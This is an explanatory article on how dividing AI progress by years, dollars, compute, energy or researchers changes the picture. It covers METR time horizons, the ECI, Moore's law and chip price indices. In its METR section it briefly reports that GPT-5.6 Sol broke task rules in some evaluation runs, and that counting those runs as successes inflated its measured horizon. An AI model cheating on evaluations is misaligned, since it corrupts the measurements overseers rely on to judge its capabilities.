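# How the choice of denominator changes conclusions about AI progress

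## What a rate of progress measures, and how the five denominators are connected

People who study technological progress usually state it as a ratio. The numerator measures what a technology can do, such as transistors on a chip, operations per second, or questions answered correctly on a test. The denominator is the quantity analysts divide the gain by or plot it against. Writing on artificial intelligence (AI) uses five denominators: years, dollars, researchers, computation and energy. The same technical record can look like acceleration under one denominator and decline under another.

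For example, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined test results with price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 for language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code. The price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, though the programming estimate rests on thirteen observations and is compatible with no fall at all. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best rose by a factor of three to eighteen each year. Both happened because companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and tokens generally got cheaper while the best models became larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering. In the paper's example, if running a model becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times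 as much running, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

### Growth rates and units

Most of the quantities involved grow exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor every year. Such growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Analysts state the line's slope as a yearly multiple, as a doubling time, or as powers of ten ("orders of magnitude") per year. For a yearly multiple g, the doubling time in years is log 2 / log g. The table applies this to figures from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

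| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The choice of unit matters most when someone has to combine rates. To combine two trends, one can multiply their yearly multiples or add their powers of ten, but doubling times T₁ and T₂ combine to 1/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂). Mixed units can also hide agreement between estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve: a halving of the computation needed for training every eight months, a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and about 3× a year, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from the prices of running models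 rather than training them. As halving times, these are 8, 6 and 7½ months.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until it predicts its training text well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference compute is the FLOP that a trained model uses to answer a question or do a task. Price-performance is a chip's speed relative to its price, which Our World in Data's *GPU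 computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar.

Several regularities in this field carry the name of law, and they differ in their denominators. Moore's law uses years: in the usual wording, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, note that roughly the same rate holds for FLOP/s per dollar, and in its general form the law covers any exponential improvement with calendar time. Wright's law uses cumulative production: cost falls by a fixed percentage, say 20%, each time the total number of units ever made doubles. (While production itself grows exponentially, both laws can fit the same data.) A scaling law relates a model's error to its computation, size and data. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

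L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Error falls towards a floor of E as N or D grows, with each further increase helping less. The formula doesn't include time, so Ho and colleagues modified it to let each parameter and token count for more each year. They estimated progress in training methods from the size of that yearly increase.

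A single test is useful as a numerator only briefly, because models soon score close to the maximum. Two broader measures have become common. The nonprofit METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The same models over the same months may show exponential growth in time horizon and linear growth in the ECI, so whether progress looks exponential or linear can depend on the numerator's scale, even before anyone chooses a denominator.

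### Rates, axes and the cost of a fixed level

Analysts use denominators in three ways. The most familiar is to express a rate, a gain per year or per dollar, such as fourteen ECI points a year. A yearly rate is easy to extrapolate, but the year is only a proxy for whatever caused the gain during that time, such as larger budgets, better chips and more researchers.

When the denominator is training compute, the rate of progress is how much better a model gets when its developer trains it with ten times more FLOP. This can differ sharply from the trend over time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured both in experiments where people did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. It related the time people needed first to calendar time, and then to the model's training compute alone. Comparing the two slopes, it attributed about 56% of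 the time saved to extra compute and 44% to better algorithms. However, the algorithmic share is whatever compute doesn't explain, so it also includes better training data and anything else that improved over time but isn't reflected in the FLOP count.

Researchers can also fix the numerator and measure how much the denominator shrinks. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The same calculation works with FLOP or joules in place of dollars. Researchers usually define algorithmic efficiency this way, as how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

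### Frontier trends and fixed-level trends

A frontier trend tracks how the best available system changes, regardless of cost. A fixed-level trend tracks how the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls. The two trends can move in opposite directions, even in a hypothetical example with just four systems.

| System | Score on a test | Cost of running the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1, best system | 60 | $100 |
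| Year 2, small system | 60 | $20 |
| Year 2, medium system | 70 | $100 |
| Year 2, best system | 80 | $400 |

The cost of a score of 60 has fallen fivefold, while the cost of the best score has risen fourfold. A customer with $100 to spend can get a score ten points higher than a year ago, and the best score has risen by twenty points. But the best system's points per dollar fell from 0.6 to 0.2, so someone using that ratio could report a steep decline even though every customer was better off.

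In describing the cost of training, Pilz and colleagues name two of these movements. The fall from $100 to $20 at an unchanged score is an access effect, since more people can now afford that score. The rise from 60 to 70 at an unchanged budget is a performance effect. The remaining ten points, from 70 to 80, came from spending more. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, higher spending accounted for a large part of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where scores improved about half as fast with the cost of the test held constant. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and programming tests.

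A frontier trend mixes better technique with higher spending, because a developer with a large enough budget can push the frontier up without any improvement in technique. A fixed-level trend removes the effect of spending, but it can only begin once a system has reached that level, so it misses the progress needed to get there. In the example, a score of 80 has no price in year 1 because no system could reach it. For this reason, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a new capability might represent a hundredfold or greater gain in efficiency that the usual measurements miss. A fixed-level trend also depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly fall in the cost of inference range from 9× to 900× across milestones.

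### From dollars to effective compute

The denominators are links in one chain. Pilz and colleagues write it as two conversions: hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. To put the conversions on a single scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new method reaches the old result with half the computation, a training run of unchanged size counts double. Growth then follows a simple rule:

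growth of effective compute = growth of spending × growth of FLOP per dollar × growth of algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. The 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency, an early use of this accounting, estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, or about 14× a year. It divided this growth among Moore's law, higher spending and better algorithms.

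Training compute also equals the joules consumed times the FLOP per joule. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, put energy at 2–6% of the development cost of leading models, against 47–67% for hardware and 29–49% for research staff. But the largest data centres now need close to a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes. An energy limit could therefore stop the growth of training compute long before electricity became a large share of the cost.

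Researchers are harder to relate to the other denominators. Spending includes their pay only if the analyst counts it, and many cost figures cover only the hardware and energy of the final training run. Their work also raises algorithmic efficiency and improves chips. Douglas and Verstyuk treat progress as a joint product of computing and labour. From payroll data for research organisations, they infer an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to computing, meaning that 1% more computing goes with 0.2% more output. If the number of researchers stayed constant and computing doubled every two years, output would then double every ten years, and papers and patents have grown at about that pace. Benchmark results in their data doubled faster, every two and a half to three years, so the relation is rough. Automated research complicates it further. In Tadepalli's model, inference compute supplies research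 labour alongside people, so computation and researchers are no longer separate denominators.

### The formula with figures for November 2026

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs are growing 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar is growing 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two implies that training compute is growing 5.2× a year, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×).

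The figures match more closely than the data justify. The training-compute trend starts in 2020, but the chip figure covers only 2023 to 2025. Within that period, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over. Epoch AI gives no starting date for its estimate that costs grow 3.5× a year. Its other estimate, from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, is 2.4× a year since 2016. Using that figure lowers the product to 3.6, below the interval for training compute. As a rough check on spending, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute bill is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but those bills include much more than training.

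Longer training runs add a complication because the chip figure measures speed per dollar of purchase price, whereas the formula requires operations per dollar. A chip does twice as much work in a six-month training run as in a three-month one. Epoch AI estimates that the training runs of leading language models have lengthened by 1.4× a year since 2020. In a breakdown that begins in 2018, it attributes the growth of training compute to more chips (1.69× a year), longer runs (1.53×) and faster chips (1.41×). Epoch AI spreads the price of a computing cluster over the training period, so a longer run costs more and the spending term already accounts for its length. If the whole price of the cluster were charged to one model, the length of the run would have to be added as a separate factor. The share of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice can also change. It rose by about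 1.1× a year in the 22 models with data.

Taking cost and computation from the same models gives a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's cost table lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and $2 million, and Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. Between the two, computation grew 4.2× a year, cost 2.9× and FLOP per dollar 1.44×. The first rate must equal the product of the other two, because FLOP per dollar here is computation divided by cost. The 1.44× rate is close to the 1.49× that Epoch AI derived from chip sales, but two models with rounded costs are weak evidence that the rates agree.

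Of the inputs to AI progress, algorithmic efficiency has the least reliable estimate and possibly the fastest growth. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Combined with 5× annual growth in training compute, that implies effective compute grows about 50× a year, with a range of 10× to 250×. Ho and colleagues had found a slower rate for 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year, but they left out improvements that developers make after the main phase of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. The median reduction was around 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×, but the sample was so small that the researchers called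 the method quite unreliable.

Multiplying the terms also suggests that each can grow independently, which may be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes of training run. According to the Epoch AI essay, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Such an innovation helps more as training budgets grow, so part of the gain that the formula assigns to algorithms would not have appeared without larger budgets. If most algorithmic progress is like that, a freeze in training budgets would slow two terms of the formula. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³. According to the same essay, models also improved over the previous year without much growth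 in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

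## Progress per year

Progress is easy to plot over time because analysts can look up when a chip or AI model was released, whereas they usually have to estimate what a model cost or how much computation went into it. However, a yearly rate doesn't separate the effects of growing budgets, better chips, more researchers and new methods.

The growth rate of one input can therefore change without visibly changing the yearly trend in capabilities. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By most measures, AI models improved faster in the later period.

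### Moore's two projections

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* in April 1965. He counted components, which included resistors and other parts as well as transistors. For each year he took the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest, rather than the number on the most complex chip anyone could make. Adding components to a chip spreads the packaging cost over more of them, but beyond some point too many chips come out defective. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50, and it had doubled roughly every year since 1959. Moore extended the trend ten years, to 65,000 components in 1975. The first version of Moore's law was thus a yearly trend in the number of components that minimized cost per component, and it rested on a handful of data points.

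In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, returned to the subject, this time counting the components on the most complex chips of each year, regardless of cost. He also divided the growth among its causes, which were larger chips, finer features, and layouts that wasted less space. Moore judged that the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so better layouts could contribute little more. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. (The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, a colleague at Intel, who was describing the performance of computers.) The yearly counts showed no sign of a slowdown, which Moore predicted by examining the causes of the growth.

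The revised rate has held up well for the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip had 80 billion in 2022, which is one doubling about every two years. For much of that time, smaller transistors were also faster and packed more densely, so it hardly mattered which of these someone meant by Moore's law. Clock speeds stopped keeping up in the mid-2000s. More recently, transistor count has also grown faster than density. Nvidia's B200, announced two years after the H100, has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many. But it consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100, so its density is only about 1.3 times as high. Over those two years, chips were ahead of Moore's 1975 schedule by transistor count but well behind it by density.

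### How METR measures a time horizon

AI has no component to count, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a substitute. METR first times skilled professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically has about four human attempts, and that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

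Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve for the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length t at which its chance of success is one half, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and the same curve gives it an 80% chance on tasks of 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts 60% success on six-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. All of these task lengths are the time a person would need, not the time the model spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

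METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of the method. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on the models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small differences between models can put the curve's estimated ceiling at almost any level.

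### The January 2026 revision

In March 2025, METR originally estimated that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Most of the tasks behind that estimate took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that rapidly improving models required longer ones. In January 2026, METR released an enlarged task set, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On this set, the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series, or about 3.6× a year. For models released since 2023, it doubled every 130.8 days, or about 6.9× a year.

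The faster figure partly reflects the new tasks. With the old tasks and testing software, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or 4.6× a year. Changing the tasks and software therefore raised the estimated yearly rate for the same period by half. A later correction to the curve fitting changed little. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 days (11× a year) to 158 days (5× a year).

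Individual horizons are far less certain than the trend, especially for the strongest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the estimate is 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. To put an upper limit on a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the set, of which Opus 4.6 could solve 14 at least some of the time. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's first estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

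METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The results also depend on how it treats cheating. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained 11 hours when it counted runs in which the model broke the rules as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these measurements robust. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

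### What modelling choices change

In March 2026 a METR researcher tested the reasonable alternatives to METR's analysis and found that most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons. Even changing the data in Opus 4.6's favor, so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the same model's horizon to just over 7 hours. Allowing for errors in the human times might lower it by 25% to 40%, though the researcher was very unsure of that correction.

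Errors in human completion times affect the slope of the trend less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about these times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that affects all models alike should have this effect, since it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, an error of 2.3× shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

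An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line, and the available data can't rule one out. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short, but lacked the data to check. Another METR researcher reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. If the estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR has misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because only the newest models can do them.

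Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal distances on METR's chart mean equal amounts of progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes, then compared it with the time humans take. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes. That puts the stretch near the start of the period to which METR's faster rate applies.

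Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a unitless scale and found that, after rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The straight line on METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability, even where the labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

### Acceleration on two kinds of scale

The ECI uses a similar statistical method to estimate ability, but it doesn't convert the result into human time, so its unit has no everyday meaning. The best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models that don't reason this way, the rate is 6 points a year.

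A straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons can describe the same progress. Rewriting METR's curve in terms of the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, gives

log(odds) = β log h − β log t

The first term on the right depends on the model and acts as its ability, and the second acts as the task's difficulty. If β is the same for every model and ability rises by a fixed amount each year, log h also rises by a fixed amount, so h grows by a fixed factor. With ECI rising 14 points a year and the time horizon growing 6.9× a year, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. This conversion is approximate because the two trends cover different periods and different tests.

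Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale. If the time horizon of AI models starts at one hour and grows sevenfold a year, it gains 6 hours in the first year and 42 in the second. This growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady on a logarithmic scale, where it would accelerate only if the doubling time got shorter. Moore's 1975 projection was a slowdown on a logarithmic scale, even though the industry would still have added more components to a chip each year than the year before. Since ECI points behave like logarithms of the time horizon, a steeper ECI line corresponds to a shorter doubling time.

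The phrase "twice as fast" can also be misread. Doubling the slope on a logarithmic scale squares the yearly multiple, so time horizons that had been growing 6.9× a year would grow 48× a year, though a reader might easily assume 13.8×.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup.

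The choice of trend line affects how one reads those data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with several different trend lines. A single straight line through the recent models rises by 29 points a year. But a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the points quite well. A jump from a larger model is a one-off gain, so under this reading a forecaster should project only the smaller increase in slope. A line drawn against dates can't show the cause. For that, METR relied on other evidence from inside Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

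### Start dates, end points and selected models

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives three doubling times for METR's time horizon: about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. These equal growth of 3.3×, 3.9× and 6.5× per year. The differences could mean progress was speeding up, but a shorter period also gives each model more influence on the result.

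The table shows how strong that influence is. It is based on the horizons that Lee and Metavert list, with a line from each starting model to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The last two columns replace the Mythos estimate of 17.4 hours with the ends of its 95% interval and leave the starting value unchanged.

| Starting model | Time horizon | Months to April 2026 | Yearly multiple | If Mythos is at 8.5 hours | If Mythos is at 55 hours |
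| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 | 6.1× | 4.8× | 8.8× |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes | 16 | 12× | 6.7× | 27× |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours | 8 | 14× | 4.8× | 79× |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 5 | 21× | 3.8× | 330× |

The last two columns give much less support for a dramatic acceleration than the central estimates do. Over three years, the uncertainty about one model hardly matters, because it is small next to a 260-fold increase. Over five months, the same uncertainty allows anything from METR's slow long-run rate to an implausibly fast one. METR's method is more stable because it fits a line through many models, but any trend covering only the past few months has the same weakness.

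The choice of models can matter just as much. Starting again from Claude Opus 4.5 but ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which reached 5.7 hours in March 2026, gives growth of only 1.6× a year. A frontier trend would exclude GPT-5.4 because Opus 4.6 had already scored higher. Among OpenAI's models alone, the time horizon fell slightly from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025, but the two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so the decline probably means nothing.

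All these rates also depend on the kind of task. METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, but with time horizons of very different lengths. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the trend itself does not hold for real work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons at 80% reliability from models' ECI scores and compared them with records of the same models' use inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend.

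METR had not measured those models' horizons directly, so the comparison involves an extra step, and four months is a short period from which to judge a growth rate. The gap in level is harder to dismiss, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. If the ratio stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmark with a fixed delay, about 22 months for a factor of 33 at METR's recent doubling time. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, the yearly rate for real work is lower than the one on METR's chart.

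## Progress per dollar

Dividing by dollars removes the effect of growing budgets, which a yearly trend includes. But it requires a price for the same product at two dates, and neither computer chips nor AI models stay the same for long. Economists faced this problem with computers long before anyone tracked the price of AI.

### How to price a product that keeps changing

A quality-adjusted price index estimates how much a product's price would have changed if its quality had stayed the same. Suppose a chip costs $300 in both year 1 and year 2, and in year 2 its maker also introduces a chip that is 40% faster for the same price. A matched-model index compares only products on sale in both years, so it shows no fall, because the old chip's price didn't change. A performance index divides price by speed and shows a fall of 29%. A hedonic index adjusts for quality using what buyers have been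 paying for it. If chips that were 40% faster cost 30% more in year 1, the new chip would have cost $390 then, so the index shows a fall of 23%.

In practice, economists estimate a hedonic index from many chips at once. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, fitted this equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

log(price) = a + b × log(performance) + d × D

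D is 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d is the change in the logarithm of the price at unchanged performance. Linking the results for successive pairs of years gives the index.

The choice of method made an enormous difference for Intel's desktop processors. Between 2009 and 2013, the official US index for microprocessors fell by 6% a year, while the preferred index of Byrne and colleagues fell by 42%. They traced the gap to Intel's price lists. Intel cut the list price of every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about 20% of the chips it introduced from 2010 to 2012. With the prices of old chips nearly frozen, a matched-model index misses the gains that arrive with new ones. (Intel may still have given large customers discounts that its lists don't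 show.)

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) came to the opposite conclusion. Its hedonic index, which described each chip by technical features such as clock speed, memory and number of cores, fell by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Flamm argued that an index based on performance alone is biased, because these features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs. In a simulation where the true price fell by $10, a regression that included only speed showed a fall of $75. Byrne and colleagues object that a list of features can easily miss performance gains, because Intel kept improving performance in other ways after clock speed stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

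A rough check suggests that the price of a unit of chip performance fell fairly fast. The average list price of newly introduced Intel chips fell 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, and performance rose 29% a year between 2004 and 2013. Together these imply a fall of about 31% a year, although a shift towards cheaper models could explain part of it.

### Computing per dollar since 1850

The longest series, from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), starts with clerks doing sums by hand. Nordhaus estimated the yearly cost of owning and running more than 200 devices, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and divided it by the amount of computing they could do. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests, ranging from the time needed for an addition to suites of real programs, into one performance index. As a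 check, a colleague timed simple arithmetic on a then-recent Dell computer. By that measure, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked index.

From 1850 to 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates for each period into yearly multiples.

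| Period | Growth in computing per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 1.01× a year |
| 1945–1955 | 1.57× |
| 1955–1965 | 1.53× |
| 1965–1975 | 1.44× |
| 1975–1985 | 1.24× |
| 1985–1995 | 2.10× |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84× |

The growth rate of computing per dollar varied a lot, though people often draw the trend as a straight line. Extrapolating the 1975–1985 rate to 1995 would have underestimated computing per dollar that year by a factor of nearly 200.

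Between 1990 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell only about a third as fast as Nordhaus's price of computing. One reason is that the price of a computer covers more than computation. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809, but its processor cost only $218. The rest paid for drives, software, assembly and other things whose prices fall more slowly. Dollars per computation is a better measure for AI than dollars per computer, because developers buy chips mainly to compute.

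Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022, using the prices of processors instead of whole computers. They found that the price of computing kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. They allowed the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, so the timing of the slowdown is approximate.

### Did cost per transistor stop falling?

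The prices of chips depend partly on what they cost to make. Flamm splits the manufacturing cost into two factors:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, roughly halved the area of a transistor. Processing costs per area stayed nearly constant over the long run, because manufacturers periodically switched to larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which they cut chips. With a new node every three years, the cost of a transistor therefore fell by 21% a year. From the mid-1990s, a new node came every two years, which increased the decline to 29% a year. But manufacturers last switched to larger wafers around 2002. The industry had expected another switch at the 22-nanometre node, in about 2012, but it did not happen.

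By Intel's account, its costs kept falling anyway. Figures it showed investors in 2015 imply that processing a given area cost 2.5 times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but that a transistor took up only about 4% as much space, so the cost per transistor fell by 89%, or 17% a year. However, Intel's 2012 figures for the same chips are different. They show costs falling by 30% a year from 2004 to 2006, while the 2015 figures show a fall of 16% a year. The decline also slows down after 2007 in the 2012 figures but speeds up at the end in the 2015 figures. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of its actual chips to a theoretical density. Intel's next node also arrived two years late. Even if Intel's cost forecast for that node was right, the delay reduced the expected fall in cost from 21% a year to under 10%.

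Companies that pay others to make their chips reported a worse cost trend. Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which graphics chips reached in 2011. He later cited Milind Shah of Google, who told a 2023 conference that the cost had stayed flat since that node. According to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, Shah's chart tracked the price of 100 million logic gates, the small circuits that make up chips. The consultancy report Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that cost per transistor is now rising at the newest nodes. Nvidia and AMD also acted as if the savings had gone, skipping a node and staying at 28 nanometres for five years.

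There is less evidence for a complete halt than the number of charts suggests. In a talk reported by the design-software company Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that all the graphs of rising costs at the time came from a single report. That report relied on a model because manufacturers publish very little about their costs.

Flamm suggests how Intel and its rivals' customers could both be right. Printing a chip requires a set of patterned plates called masks, and the price of a set rose from at most $700,000 at the 130-nanometre node to between $10 million and $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $15 million set adds $15 to the cost of each chip if a company makes a million of them, but only 30 cents if it makes 50 million. Intel sold hundreds of millions of processors a year, so its costs could keep falling after smaller buyers' costs had stopped falling. On this account,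 transistors stopped getting cheaper at different times for different companies, and the decline had slowed markedly for all of them by the late 2010s.

### What a dollar buys in AI chips

Computing per dollar can still grow when transistors stop getting cheaper, if designers get more computing out of each one. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers, while release prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore doubled every 2 to 2.5 years, or grew 32% to 41% a year. The speed at which chips move data to and from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, it doubled about once a decade, so the gain is far smaller for tasks where the processor spends its time waiting for data.

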